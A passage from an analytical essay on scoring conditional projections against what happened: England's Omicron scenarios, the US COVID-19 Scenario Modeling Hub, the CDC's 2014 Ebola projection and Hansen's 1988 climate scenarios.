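England in December 2021 provides a better test. Omicron infections were doubling about every two days. On 8 December the government announced Plan B, which made masks compulsory in most indoor public places, asked people to work from home and required a Covid pass at some venues. Its scientific advisers then set out what might happen if it took no further measures, and it took very few. Fraser Nelson recounts in *How Britain (narrowly) avoided lockdown last Christmas* that the cabinet met on 20 December and decided against a lockdown.

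The scenarios came from SPI-M-O, a committee of epidemic modellers that advised the government. The committee used models from the University of Warwick and the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine (LSHTM). The table gives the peak ranges in SPI-M-O's *Consensus statement on COVID-19, 15 December 2021* (2021), with approximate real peaks in the last row. Steps 1 and 2 are stages of England's exit from lockdown in spring 2021. In Step 1, pubs and most shops stayed closed. In Step 2, shops reopened and pubs could serve customers outdoors, but households still couldn't mix indoors.

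| Scenario for England | Hospital admissions per day at peak | Deaths per day at peak |
|---|---|---|
| Plan B only | 3,000–10,000 | 600–6,000 |
| Return to Step 2 | 3,000–7,000 | 500–3,000 |
| Return to Step 1 | 1,500–5,000 | 200–2,000 |
| What happened, under Plan B | a little over 2,000 | about 250 |

The actual peaks were well below the Plan B ranges and inside the ranges for a return to something close to lockdown. *Voluntary risk mitigation behaviour can reduce impact of SARS-CoV-2* (Brooks-Pollock, Northstone and colleagues, 2023) reports 15,208 deaths between 26 November 2021 and 1 March 2022, an average of about 160 a day. A month of deaths at even the lowest projected peak would have exceeded that total.

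The Plan B row of SPI-M-O's table can be scored, even though the table was labelled "not forecasts or predictions", because the row's condition about government policy held almost exactly. The minutes of *Ninety-ninth SAGE meeting on COVID-19, 16 December 2021* (2021), where the government's main group of scientific advisers discussed the scenarios, also give the result as a minimum, with modelling indicating "at least 3,000" admissions a day without further intervention.

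The same advisers also made an actual forecast, which was much more accurate. They thought it highly likely that England would have 1,000 to 2,000 hospital admissions a day by the end of the year, and admissions were near the top of that range. Most of those patients had already caught the virus or would do so within days, so the forecast depended little on how people would behave over Christmas.

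The Plan B scenarios depended heavily on what they assumed about people's behaviour. SPI-M-O had warned on 15 December that spontaneous behaviour change could make "a big difference in either direction". In an appendix to SPI-M-O's *Statement on COVID-19, 19 December 2021* (2021), its chairs explained that neither model predicted how people would respond to the perceived risk. The scenarios therefore assumed both no further restrictions and no extra caution. SPI-M-O wrote this down before the wave peaked, so it isn't an excuse made up afterwards.

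### Why the Omicron peak was lower

Keeling and Dyson, two of the Warwick modellers, later attributed the overestimates to four things in *A retrospective assessment of forecasting the peak…* (2024): Omicron was milder than Delta, more people got boosters, infections passed on more quickly, and people changed their behaviour. SPI-M-O had already largely allowed for Omicron's mildness and the boosters, so they can't explain much of the error in its table.

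Keeling and Dyson estimate that an Omicron infection was about half as likely as a Delta infection to put someone in hospital. LSHTM had assumed the two variants were equally severe in people with the same immunity. But the Warwick results behind the table of 15 December assumed Omicron was only 20% to 50% as severe, or that vaccines gave correspondingly better protection. Even at 20%, Warwick's model projected a peak of 3,000 to 9,000 admissions a day. The table also assumed 3 to 6 million booster doses a week. The real programme peaked at over 850,000 doses a day, or about 6 million a week. England's boosters were therefore part of the scenario and don't make the test unfair.

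The speed of transmission matters because of how modellers work out the reproduction number, the average number of people each case infects. In the simplest model it is

R = 1 + rρ

where r is the daily growth rate and ρ is the average infectious period in days. Omicron's growth rate was about 0.4. With an infectious period of seven days, each case infects 1 + 0.4 × 7 = 3.8 people, but with five days it infects only 3. Both versions produce the same early growth, so early data can't distinguish them. The version with the lower R peaks sooner, after fewer infections. This was an error in the model, and no condition about restrictions or behaviour excuses it. It was also hard to avoid: SPI-M-O's *Consensus statement on COVID-19, 22 December 2021* (2021) noted that a shorter interval between infections would mean a lower peak, but the committee knew of no evidence for one. Later studies have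 disagreed about how much shorter it was.

Keeling and Dyson consider behaviour "arguably most important". Until about 13 December, Omicron's daily growth rate was about 0.4 higher than Delta's. The difference then dropped to about 0.2 in all seven English regions at nearly the same time. In their simple model, lowering the growth rate from 0.4 to 0.2 cuts peak daily infections from 4.4% of the population to 1.9%. Because the change was so sudden and uniform, they suspect a national cause, such as Plan B, alarm about Omicron or the approach of Christmas, but they can't separate their effects.

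In December 2021, Brooks-Pollock and colleagues surveyed nearly 9,000 members of long-running British health studies about their holiday plans. More than 95% were taking some precaution, and fewer than half of those gave Plan B as the reason. Using the answers in a model, the researchers estimated that voluntary precautions could lower the reproduction number from 2.5–3.5 to 1.8–2.2 and reduce deaths by up to 24%. Volunteers in health studies are probably more careful than most people, and some won't have done what they planned, so the real effect may have been smaller.

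These two analyses lead to very different judgements of the scenarios. In Keeling and Dyson's model, without the extra caution that began in December, even the milder and faster Omicron would have led to about 27,000 admissions a day at the peak. That counterfactual also removes Plan B and the holidays, so it differs somewhat from SPI-M-O's scenario, but it suggests that 3,000 to 10,000 was too low for a population that took no extra care. The figures from Brooks-Pollock and colleagues suggest that caution mattered less. Their model gives 12,000 to 46,000 deaths without any precautions, depending on severity and vaccine protection, and the real toll was near the bottom of that range even with precautions.

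The estimates differ partly because Keeling and Dyson looked at the peak and the other team looked at total deaths, and slowing an epidemic lowers its peak more than its total. Keeling and Dyson also inferred behaviour from the epidemic itself, so anything else that slowed the virus but was missing from their model would look like caution. The smaller estimate is therefore easier to believe, though it relies on what people said they would do.

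On either view, SAGE misjudged the public. On 16 December its members had already seen data showing that people were wearing masks more and meeting less, but they concluded that these changes were "unlikely on their own" to avert the large wave of hospital admissions. That was a forecast about behaviour rather than a condition, and it looks wrong, because admissions peaked a third below the stated minimum. The advisers were right to expect a very large wave of infections. According to *Dynamics of competing SARS-CoV-2 variants during the Omicron epidemic in England*, nearly 7% of the population was infected at one time in January 2022.

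### Which scenarios the modellers ran

On 18 December, Nelson, then editor of The Spectator, asked Graham Medley on Twitter why the official papers had no scenario like JP Morgan's. Medley chaired SPI-M-O and was a professor at LSHTM. The Spectator kept a web page comparing official Covid scenarios with what happened, and Nelson had noticed that the bank's analysts disagreed with LSHTM's latest projections. The analysts assumed a milder Omicron and shorter hospital stays, and projected that Covid patients would occupy about a third as many beds at the end of January as at the peak a year earlier.

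Nelson's *My Twitter conversation with the chairman of the Sage Covid modelling committee* reproduces Medley's answers, which caused an uproar. "We generally model what we are asked to model," Medley wrote, and added that decision-makers are generally interested only in "situations where decisions have to be made". Nelson took this to mean that ministers were seeing only scenarios that called for restrictions.

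Sam Freedman, in *New approach needed to avoid Covid data disputes and modelling misunderstanding*, called the reaction an unfortunate misunderstanding, but thought Medley's wording had invited it. Medley and other modellers replied in The Spectator that the worst case was one of many possible futures they had considered. Some of what Medley said described routine practice, since officials have to tell modellers which policies they are considering, and several of LSHTM's slides for SPI-M-O carry the heading "Requested control measures". The modellers had also considered a mild variant, with Warwick running scenarios in which Omicron was 10% and 20% as severe as Delta.

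Nelson was still right about the main point. A minister deciding whether to impose restrictions needs to know how likely it is that hospitals will cope without them. If modellers leave out scenarios in which no restrictions are needed, the lowest number in their table looks like the best case when it is only the mildest case that someone asked for. SPI-M-O's chairs said on 19 December that they could not tell which scenarios were most likely. That was honest, but it left ministers to estimate the probabilities themselves, and some turned to JP Morgan's note. Covid patients in English hospitals peaked in January at about half the number a year earlier. This was higher than JP Morgan's figure for the end of the month, but hospitals coped without new restrictions, as the bank's analysts had said they would.

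Nelson and Medley argued mostly about severity, but a scenario with more cautious behaviour might have been more useful. SPI-M-O had one by 22 December. Warwick's modellers assumed that, from 28 December, people would voluntarily reduce their mixing by half as much as a return to Step 2 would. They found that this lowered peak hospital pressure by only 10% to 20%. Keeling and Dyson later estimated that people had changed their behaviour about two weeks earlier than the modellers assumed, when the change would have had much more effect.

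### Scoring only the scenarios that came close

England's wave was a single event, so a critic could suspect that someone had picked it because the projections did badly. The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub has a much larger record, with nearly 1.8 million projections between February 2021 and November 2022. In *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023) set out to judge the models without counting it against them when a scenario didn't come true.

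The evaluation covers 14 rounds of projections. In each, four to nine teams projected weekly cases, hospital admissions and deaths under four scenarios, which usually combined two levels of one uncertain factor with two levels of another. For example, a round might combine high or low vaccine uptake with a more or less transmissible variant. The Hub then merged the teams' results into one projection.

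To choose which scenarios to score, Howerton and colleagues first discarded every week after an unanticipated variant came to cause more than half of US infections. This removed 79 of 400 projected weeks. On average, such a variant reached that share 22 weeks into a projection. For the remaining weeks, they compared each scenario's assumptions with vaccination data and published estimates of the variants' characteristics, and kept the closest scenario. When the data didn't show which of two scenarios was closer, they kept both. This left 31% of all combinations of scenario and week.

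They scored these projections in two ways. The simpler one measures how often the real number fell inside the projection's 95% interval, which should happen 95% of the time. The other, the weighted interval score, also penalises wide intervals. For a 95% interval, the penalty is the width of the interval plus 40 times the distance by which the real number falls outside it. If a team projects 2,000 to 5,000 admissions and there are 6,000, its penalty is 3,000 + 40 × 1,000 = 43,000. A team that projected 1,000 to 7,000 would get a penalty of 6,000. The full score combines the penalties for 11 intervals of different widths with the error of the middle estimate, and a lower score is better.

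| Result for the combined projection | Cases | Hospital admissions | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real number inside the 95% interval | 79% | 80% | 78% |
| Same, for the median individual model | 40% | 42% | 42% |
| Score relative to assuming no change from current levels | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| Score relative to forecasts made four weeks ahead | 1.48 | 1.41 | 2.04 |

The individual models were badly overconfident even when their scenarios were close to what happened. Combining them helped a great deal, but the combined projection was still overconfident. It scored clearly better than assuming that nothing would change. It scored worse than forecasts made four weeks ahead, which is unsurprising because those usually used much newer data. It anticipated only 24% of the periods when numbers were rising.

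The Hub's projections for the first Omicron wave were among its successes. They tracked the wave closely and beat the four-week forecasts for cases and admissions. Howerton and colleagues suggest that early data from South Africa helped, and that Americans' behaviour stayed fairly stable. If they are right about behaviour, this fits the view that a sudden change in behaviour was a large part of the problem with the projections for England. The Hub did worst with the Delta wave, missing both its timing and its size, even though the scenarios had covered the variant's real transmissibility. A projection can therefore fail badly even when its stated assumptions are roughly correct.

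If the models were sound, the scenarios closest to reality should have produced the most accurate projections. They did in 24 of 42 comparisons. In the other 18, a scenario with less realistic assumptions, or weeks that the researchers had discarded, scored better, which suggests that the combined projection was sometimes right for the wrong reasons. A critic or defender who picks the scenario that best matches the death toll can therefore pick the wrong one.

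The method could not test assumptions about restrictions, which are central to the disputes about Sweden and England. The Hub's first four rounds included scenarios about restrictions and how well people complied with them. Howerton and colleagues had data on official policies and people's movements, but nothing detailed enough to show which of those scenarios had come closest to the truth, so they treated them all as equally realistic.

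## The 2014 Ebola projection of 1.4 million cases

In September 2014, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) projected that Liberia and Sierra Leone could have 1.4 million Ebola cases by 20 January 2015. By mid-January, health authorities had recorded about 21,000 in all of West Africa. Critics called the projection a failed forecast, while officials said the difference showed that a disaster had been averted. Unlike most such disputes, this one has some evidence to help settle it. The CDC later reran its model for Liberia, and other researchers compared the date when the epidemic began to shrink with the dates when treatment beds opened.

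### From 550,000 to 1.4 million

Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues (2014) published the projection in the CDC's weekly report as *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic*. It assumed no "additional interventions or changes in community behavior", such as fewer unsafe burials. Ebola spreads through body fluids, and mourners can catch it by washing or touching a body. Like the condition in Report 9, this assumption rules out both new official measures and people's own precautions, but it assumes that existing measures continue.

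The team built the model in a spreadsheet that sorts patients into three groups. A patient at home without effective isolation infects 1.8 others on average, a patient in a treatment unit infects 0.12, and a patient at home or in the community with precautions, including a safe burial if needed, infects 0.18. In late August, the team put 10% of Liberia's patients in treatment units, 8% in the safer community group and 82% at home without isolation. The average patient then infected

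0.10 × 0.12 + 0.08 × 0.18 + 0.82 × 1.8 ≈ 1.5

people, so the epidemic kept growing. Reported cases in the two countries were doubling about every 20 days. Extending that growth to 20 January gave about 550,000 cases.

The 1.4 million figure includes an estimate of unreported cases. From the reported cases, the model estimated that Ebola patients in Liberia occupied 143 beds on 28 August, but experts thought the number was 320. The team concluded that the true number of cases was about 2.5 times the reported number. This multiplier was slightly high even on this evidence, since 320 is only 2.2 times 143 and the model gave 367 beds with the multiplier applied. The team applied the multiplier, based on one day's bed count in one country, to both countries for the whole period.

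Meltzer and colleagues acknowledged that the multiplier could change over time and vary by region. They also wrote that it might be better to limit such projections to about three months, although their own ran to 20 January, nearly five months after their last data.

### The scenario in which the epidemic ends

The same paper includes a scenario in which 70% of patients are in treatment units or safer community settings by late December. With 25% in units and 45% in the community, the average patient infects

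0.25 × 0.12 + 0.45 × 0.18 + 0.30 × 1.8 ≈ 0.65

people, and the epidemic is almost over by 20 January. In a related set of scenarios, every 30 days of delay roughly tripled the number of daily cases at the peak. The US government and international organisations had just promised more help, and the paper's summary says that as the measures took hold, the higher projections would "become very unlikely".

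Most headlines left this scenario out. The Columbia Journalism Review's *Don't treat worst-case scenarios as facts* (2014) lists The New York Times, The Washington Post and other outlets that led with 1.4 million. KFF's *CDC Report Estimates Up To 1.4M Ebola Cases By January 2015* shows that CNN kept the condition in its first sentence, and another KFF news summary includes one headline about how a swift response might stem the epidemic. But a Press Herald feature on Meltzer reported that the worst-case figures got the most attention, partly because health officials highlighted them when asking for money and staff.

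CJR made a different mistake. It described 8,000 and 21,000 cases by 30 September as the CDC's best-case and worst-case scenarios, and noted that the real count was only 7,178. Both figures come from a single projection, 8,000 without the multiplier and 21,000 with it, so the reported count should be compared with 8,000. The reported count also includes Guinea, which the projection left out and which already had 771 cases by the end of August. The other two countries therefore had at most about 6,400 cases, and the projection was roughly a quarter too high after only one month.

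### The criticism and the CDC's reply

Some experts objected within days. The London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine's *Expert reaction to Centers for Disease Control (CDC) estimate* (2014) quotes Peter Piot, a co-discoverer of the virus, as saying that the range of uncertainty was enormous and that "we should certainly not assume that our collective efforts won't have any impact". He was right about the uncertainty, but the CDC had assumed no further impact only as a condition of the projection. On the day of publication its director, Tom Frieden, said his gut feeling was that the actions under way would "make that worst-case scenario not come to pass". In November he told a Senate hearing that the CDC no longer expected that scenario, as Medical Xpress (2014) reported. The CDC therefore didn't add the condition after the projection failed to come true.

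In November, Butler (2014) reported in *Models overestimate Ebola cases*, a Nature news story, that models had "failed to accurately project the outbreak's course", using examples from other teams. Rivers (2014) replied in a letter to Nature that this misrepresented the models' purpose, and that case counts below the baseline had been early signs that the response was working. However, low counts are a sign of a working response only if the baseline was about right.

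Aaron King, an ecologist who studied the forecasts, credited the early models with alerting the world but said that most of their predictions "turned out to be overstated", according to the University of Michigan's *Faulty modeling studies led to overstated predictions of Ebola outbreak* (2015). He blamed avoidable mistakes and told the Press Herald that people lose confidence in public health when experts raise false alarms. *Mathematical modeling of the West Africa Ebola epidemic* (Chretien, Riley and George, 2015) reviewed 66 Ebola modelling studies and found that most forecasts had predicted many more cases than occurred.

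The Press Herald called the CDC's estimate "65 times worse" than what happened. That ratio compares a projection that includes unreported cases with a count that doesn't. Comparing the projection of 550,000 reported cases with the 21,000 actually reported gives a factor of about 26, or slightly more if Guinea's cases are removed from the count. Even the whole epidemic produced only 28,652 reported cases and 11,325 deaths, according to *US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and Its Partners’ Contributions*.

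"I am not sorry," Meltzer told the Press Herald. In *Ebola in West Africa*, Frieden and Damon (2015) gave the CDC's fuller reply, saying that the worst-case scenario had helped to stimulate a massive global response and that the scenario with intervention had been accurate. They reported that the latter projected 10,000 to 27,000 cases in Liberia by late January, and that 8,500 to 24,000 occurred. The upper figures seem to include unreported cases, so it is more useful to compare the lower ones, which are close. Frieden and Damon inferred from the similar shape of the case curves that the share of patients in isolation had risen much as in the scenario, but they did not measure that share. The accuracy of the scenario with intervention is also little evidence for or against the projection of 550,000 cases without it.

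### When Liberia's epidemic turned

Cases in Lofa County, where Liberia's epidemic began, were falling by the end of August, before the CDC published its projection. *Ebola and Its Control in Liberia, 2014–2015* (Nyenswah, Kateh and colleagues, 2016) puts the national peak in early October. In the county that contains Monrovia, the capital, the number of bodies testing positive for Ebola peaked in the week of 15 September. People who die of Ebola usually die about two weeks after catching it, so infections there probably peaked around the start of September.

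Some treatment beds opened in time to contribute. In mid-July Liberia had only two treatment units, with 20 beds each. Médecins Sans Frontières opened a 120-bed unit in Monrovia in mid-August, and other units opened in September. By the end of that month there were more beds than new cases.

Most of the later aid came after the peak. The US military built 11 treatment units in Liberia that treated only 28 patients, and nine of the units never had a patient, according to Stars and Stripes' *11 US Ebola treatment centers treated only 28 patients*. The review *The Ebola outbreak, 2013–2016* reports that the United Nations did not reach its target of two beds for every patient until January 2015. Officials planned more than 80 smaller community care centres, but fewer than ten opened.

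Meanwhile, Liberians had changed their behaviour. Nyenswah and colleagues describe people avoiding physical contact, setting up handwashing stations with chlorinated water and travelling less. Some communities organised their own contact tracing. The government had prompted some of these changes. It had declared a state of emergency in August, ordered cremations in Monrovia and run a campaign to persuade people that Ebola was real. People could act on that advice straight away, whereas a treatment unit took weeks or months to build.

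Two studies of Lofa emphasise different causes of the decline. Fast, Mekaru and colleagues (2015), in *The Role of Social Mobilization in Controlling Ebola Virus in Lofa County*, simulated the county's epidemic with the beds that were available, and matched the real curve only when they also let people change their behaviour. *The impact of control strategies and behavioural changes* credits the expansion of Lofa's treatment centre from 10 beds to 100 with a strong contribution to the decline over the next three weeks. It estimates that without the expansion the outbreak would have kept growing for weeks longer. The two findings are compatible, because the beds could have been necessary even though they were not enough on their own. A model of the whole country, *Spatiotemporal spread of the 2014 outbreak of Ebola virus disease in Liberia*, attributes the decline to treatment units, safe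 burials and household protection kits.

### Dividing the gap

The original model projected about 23,000 reported cases in Liberia by 31 October, but there were 6,525. The CDC's rerun of the model gives a rough estimate of how much of that gap was due to treatment units and safer community care. In *Effectiveness of Ebola Treatment Units and Community Care Centers*, Washington and Meltzer (2015) first adjusted the model until it matched the real case counts. The best fit had 20% of patients in treatment units and 35% in safer community settings from 23 September. They then simulated what would have happened if those patients had been at home without isolation. This added 2,244 cases when they removed only the treatment units, 4,487 when they removed only the community measures, and 9,097 when they removed both.

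Treatment units and community measures together prevent more cases than the sum of what each prevents alone, so the credit for each depends on whether the other was in place. Treatment units prevent 4,610 cases if the community measures are also operating and 2,244 if they aren't. The table gives these ranges as shares of the gap of about 16,500 cases.

| Explanation | Reported cases by 31 October | Share of the gap |
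|---|---|---|
| Treatment units | 2,244–4,610 | 14–28% |
| Safer care and burials in the community | 4,487–6,853 | 27–42% |
| Both together | 9,097 | 55% |
| Changes before 23 September and errors in the model | about 7,400 | 45% |

The community row mixes official work with people's own precautions. Much of it is probably due to those precautions, since so few care centres opened and Nyenswah and colleagues estimate that burial teams collected fewer than half of all bodies. The 55% is also uncertain, because Washington and Meltzer used the case counts to work out what share of patients were isolated. Anything else that slowed the virus, or a mistake in the original growth rate, could therefore look like isolation.

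Part of the remaining 45% reflects beds and precautions added between 28 August, when the original data ended, and 23 September. But the model also seems to have overestimated how fast cases would grow. The World Health Organization, also assuming no change in control measures, projected about 21,000 cases in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone combined by early November, fewer than the CDC projected for Liberia alone. The comparison is rough because the WHO had about two more weeks of data and left out suspected cases. Still, the two projections assumed similar conditions, so part of the difference probably comes from the modelling.

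A small error in the growth rate would have greatly changed the projected total for January. Liberia had about 1,550 reported cases on 28 August. If cases had doubled every 20 days, there would have been about 236,000 by 20 January, and if they had doubled every 15 days, about 1.3 million. Meltzer and colleagues gave Liberia's doubling time as 15 to 20 days, but their range for the January total reflected only the multiplier. An error in the growth rate could therefore account for hundreds of thousands of the projected cases that did not occur.

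The slower rate can't explain why Liberia had only about 8,500 cases by late January, because it still gives nearly 30 times as many. The spreadsheet might also have exaggerated growth by treating each country as one large community, where growth slows noticeably only after 40% to 50% of the population has been infected. The Economist's *Predictions with a purpose* reports that Ebola tends to cluster in small social groups, so real outbreaks can run out of new people to infect much sooner. But only about 0.2% of Liberians had a reported case by January, so clustering alone probably didn't end a nationwide epidemic. Most of the decline must have come from changes in what people and health workers did.

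The multiplier added about 850,000 cases to the headline figure, but it explains none of the gap between 550,000 and the recorded cases. In January 2015, the CDC lowered it to 1.5 for Liberia and 2.0 for Sierra Leone and Guinea, citing current conditions (*Questions and Answers*, 2015). With those multipliers, the September headline figure would have been between 825,000 and 1.1 million.

The aid that arrived after the projection can explain very little of the gap in Liberia, no matter how much the projection helped secure that aid. The aid had more time to help in Sierra Leone, where the outbreak came under control about two months later than in Liberia, according to emptywheel's blog post *Ebola Outbreak Finally Receding in Sierra Leone; CDC Modeling Was Incredibly Accurate* (2015).

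## James Hansen's 1988 climate scenarios

Climate scientists can measure greenhouse gases, the main inputs to their models, separately from temperature, whereas the CDC's Ebola team had to infer isolation from case counts. They have therefore been able to test the projections that the NASA scientist James Hansen presented to the US Senate in June 1988, and estimate how much of the error came from wrong assumptions about greenhouse gases.

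### The three scenarios

*Global climate changes as forecast by Goddard Institute for Space Studies three-dimensional model* (Hansen, Fung and colleagues, 1988) presents projections for three scenarios, despite the word "forecast" in its title. In Scenario A, greenhouse gas emissions keep growing at the rates of the 1970s and 1980s, by about 1.5% a year on average. In Scenario B their growth slows, and in Scenario C drastic cuts stop the gases' heating effect from increasing after 2000. Scenarios B and C, but not A, also include a volcanic eruption in 1995 as large as that of El Chichón in Mexico in 1982, which would cool the planet for a year or two.

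Hansen and colleagues wrote that Scenario A "must eventually be on the high side of reality", because resources are finite and people worry about the environment. They described the cuts in Scenario C as more drastic than people had generally imagined, and called Scenario B "perhaps the most plausible of the three".

Hansen (1988) gave senators a different impression in his spoken testimony, *Greenhouse Effect and Global Climate Change*. He said the scenarios ranged from "business as usual, which is scenario A" to "draconian emission cuts" in Scenario C. He used Scenario B for his maps of future temperatures, but called it only "intermediate". The paper was attached to his testimony, but a senator who only listened could easily have thought Hansen expected Scenario A.

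### Radiative forcing

The model calculates warming from radiative forcing, a change in the Earth's energy balance caused by factors such as extra carbon dioxide or a brighter sun. Scientists measure it in watts per square metre. In testimony reprinted by the Pulitzer Center (1989), Hansen showed senators a 1.1-watt bulb from his Christmas lights. He said the greenhouse gases added over the previous 30 years were heating the Earth as much as one such bulb over every square metre, lit day and night. The Earth absorbs 238 watts per square metre from the sun, so the bulb adds about half of one per cent.

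A planet warms when it absorbs more energy than it gives off. As it warms, it radiates more heat into space, until the two flows balance again. This takes a long time because the oceans warm slowly, so temperature lags behind forcing.

Scientists can use forcing to add up the effects of different gases and compare the total with what happened. The table shows this comparison, using figures from RealClimate (2018), a blog by climate scientists. The warming rates cover 1984 to 2017, and the forcing comparison covers 1984 to 2012.

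| Scenario | Greenhouse gases | Large eruption | Warming per decade | Growth in forcing compared with reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Emissions keep growing exponentially | None | 0.33°C | Almost twice as much |
| B | Forcing grows roughly in a straight line | 1995 | 0.28°C | 20–30% too much |
| C | Forcing stops growing in 2000 | 1995 | 0.16°C | About 40% too little |
| What happened | Between B and C | 1991 (Pinatubo) | 0.19–0.21°C | – |

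### Patrick Michaels's testimony

On 29 July 1998 the climatologist Patrick Michaels testified to a House committee about the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty to limit emissions. According to the text published by the Cato Institute, he said that Hansen's model had predicted a rise of 0.45°C between 1988 and 1997, while surface thermometers showed only 0.11°C. He called the forecast "an astounding failure".

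Michaels didn't mention in his written testimony that there were three scenarios. Lambert (2006), in *Pat Michaels*, compared the graph Michaels used with the original in the 1988 paper and found that he had erased the curves for Scenarios B and C, leaving only Scenario A. Skeptical Science, a website that rebuts climate myths, notes that Michael Crichton's novel *State of Fear* later repeated the claim that Hansen had been wrong by 300%.

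Lambert, who calls the graph fraudulent, says Hansen publicly objected at least twice. In 2006 Michaels replied that the other scenarios "weren't germane", because Hansen had called Scenario A business as usual and the next ten years had brought no major legislation or technological change.

Hansen's loose label gives this defence some support, but it fails for two reasons. Michaels had used the graph as evidence against the climate model, so he needed the scenario closest to what had happened, whatever its label. He was also wrong about legislation. Governments had agreed in the Montreal Protocol of 1987 to cut emissions of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, to protect the ozone layer. Scenario A assumes that these emissions grow by 3% a year, but they fell sharply. Skeptical Science shows in another article that by 1998 real greenhouse forcing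 was closest to Scenario C.

Later in the same testimony, Michaels told the committee that slower growth in greenhouse gases was a possible reason for the missing warming, and that the evidence was starting to support it. He cited newer work by Hansen that he said showed carbon dioxide building up at about 60% of the rate usually projected. If greenhouse gases had grown more slowly than in Scenario A, at least some of the gap between 0.45°C and 0.11°C did not come from an error in the model.

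Nine years was also too short for a fair test. In a draft memoir, Hansen (2021) puts the typical random fluctuation in a year's global temperature at 0.13°C. If two years fluctuate independently, the difference between them typically varies by about 0.18°C (0.13 × √2), more than the rise Michaels reported. Lambert argued the comparison should begin in 1987, the last year of observations in Hansen's paper. Starting then raises the observed warming to 0.18°C, against 0.44°C in Scenario A, and cuts the error from about 300% to about 150%.

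### Early claims of success

Hansen's defenders also drew conclusions too early. *Hansen's 1988 projections* (RealClimate, 2007), by Gavin Schmidt, compared Scenario B with observations from 1984 to 2006. The model had warmed by 0.24°C per decade and the world by 0.21°C to 0.24°C, depending on the dataset. Schmidt, who worked for Hansen, estimated that Scenario B's forcing was only 5% to 10% too high, and wrote that among climate forecasts made ahead of time, "this comes as close as you get".

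But Scenario C had also warmed by 0.24°C per decade, despite its much lower forcing in later years. Schmidt acknowledged that random variation could hide large differences in forcing over such a short period. By 2017 Scenario B was clearly too warm.

Stephen McIntyre, a prominent critic of climate research, took a more careful position in Climate Audit's *Hansen Scenarios A and B* (2008). He found that carbon dioxide levels up to 2006 were almost the same in Scenario A, Scenario B and reality. Most of the difference in forcing between the scenarios came from a rough allowance for minor gases, which Hansen and colleagues made in Scenario A by doubling the effect of the two main CFCs. McIntyre thought it unfair to judge the model by Scenario A's temperatures, and equally unfair to credit it with a right answer based on the wrong gas levels. He suggested rerunning the model with the observed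 levels.

### Rescoring 17 old projections

In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020), Hausfather, Drake and colleagues found a way to rescore old models without rerunning them. They collected 17 projections, from simple models of 1970 to the one in the IPCC's 2001 report. The team was not fully independent of Hansen's group, because Schmidt was one of its four members, but it published its data and code.

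"Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections" first compared projected and observed warming over the years after each model's publication, without any correction. It counted a projection as consistent with observations if the 95% confidence interval for the difference included zero. Ten of the 17 projections met this test. Four projected too much warming, including Hansen's Scenarios A and B, and three projected too little, including Scenario C.

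They then worked out the forcing behind each projection, using published formulas and graphs. For the real world they used 1,000 estimates of how human activity had changed forcing, because nobody knows the exact value, and combined them with five temperature records. For each model and for the observations, they calculated

warming per CO₂ doubling = 3.7 × ΔT / ΔF

where ΔT is the change in temperature, ΔF is the change in forcing and 3.7 watts per square metre is the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide. If forcing rises by 1 watt per square metre while the world warms by 0.5°C, for example, the result is 1.85°C. They estimated ΔT/ΔF by fitting a line through all the years, which makes the result less sensitive to the choice of first and last year.

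Fourteen of the 17 projections passed this second test. Five of them, including Hansen's Scenarios A and B, had failed the first. A model published by Mitchell in 1970 passed the first test but failed the second. It had projected about the right amount of warming only because it combined too little forcing with too strong a response, and the two errors offset each other. Scenario C and a 1971 model by Rasool and Schneider failed both tests.

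The same approach splits the error in Scenario B. Between 1988 and 2017 it projected about 54% too much warming, and its forcing grew 27% too fast. Warming is forcing multiplied by warming per unit of forcing, so the two errors multiply:

1.54 ≈ 1.27 × 1.21

The model therefore warmed about 21% too much for each unit of forcing. With the right forcing, Scenario B would have been about 21% too warm instead of 54%.

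Some of this 21% may arise because the model figures are air temperatures everywhere, while the observations use water temperatures over the oceans, which warm more slowly. Hausfather and colleagues estimate that this difference inflates the models' warming by about 7% compared with observations. Most of the rest probably comes from the high climate sensitivity of Hansen's model, meaning the warming it eventually produces when carbon dioxide doubles. Its sensitivity was 4.2°C, and RealClimate estimated in 2018 that about 3.6°C would have fitted better.

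RealClimate also corrected Scenario B for its forcing, but overstated how well the result matched observations. It cut the projected trend of 0.28°C per decade by 20% to 30%, which gave 0.20°C to 0.22°C, and called this "remarkably close to the observations". But if the forcing was 20% to 30% too high, the trend should be divided by 1.2 to 1.3, which gives 0.22°C to 0.23°C, still slightly too warm.

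The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. commented on Schmidt's *How good have climate models been at truly predicting the future?* (2019) that the study confirmed "the Hansen forecasts ran hot". He is right about Scenarios A and B, and Scenario B's response was probably somewhat too strong even after the correction. But an error of 21% is much smaller than the 300% that Michaels's figures implied.

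### Why the forcing was too high

RealClimate found that overestimated CFCs accounted for almost all of the excess forcing in Scenario B, while overestimates of methane and nitrous oxide roughly cancelled out other influences that the scenario had left out. *Greenhouse Effect of Chlorofluorocarbons and Other Trace Gases* (Hansen, Lacis and Prather, 1989) estimated that CFCs were then causing about a quarter of the yearly increase in greenhouse forcing. According to Hansen and Sato (2001), the growth of forcing from greenhouse gases slowed from almost 5 watts per square metre per century around 1980 to about 3, largely because of international action.

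Much of the gap therefore did come from a policy response, but one aimed mainly at ozone depletion. Hansen's team had designed the scenarios in 1983, and governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol in 1987, the year before Hansen testified. The scenarios were already partly out of date when the senators saw them, and his testimony came too late to have prompted the treaty.

Some of the forcing error came from scientific mistakes rather than from human decisions that scientists couldn't have foreseen. Scientists have since revised their estimates of past methane levels downwards, for instance, and several models from the 1970s left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide. Attributing the whole error to a failed assumption about emissions would excuse these mistakes.

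### What rescoring can't repair

Hausfather and colleagues rescaled the models' results instead of rerunning the models, a method that works well only if forcing changes gradually. In Scenario C, forcing stays roughly constant after 2000, but temperatures keep rising because the oceans are still warming in response to earlier forcing. Dividing the warming by the small increase in forcing makes the model look far too sensitive. They also gave each projection a skill score, on which 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than assuming no change. Rescaling lowered Scenario C's score from 0.66 to 0.28.

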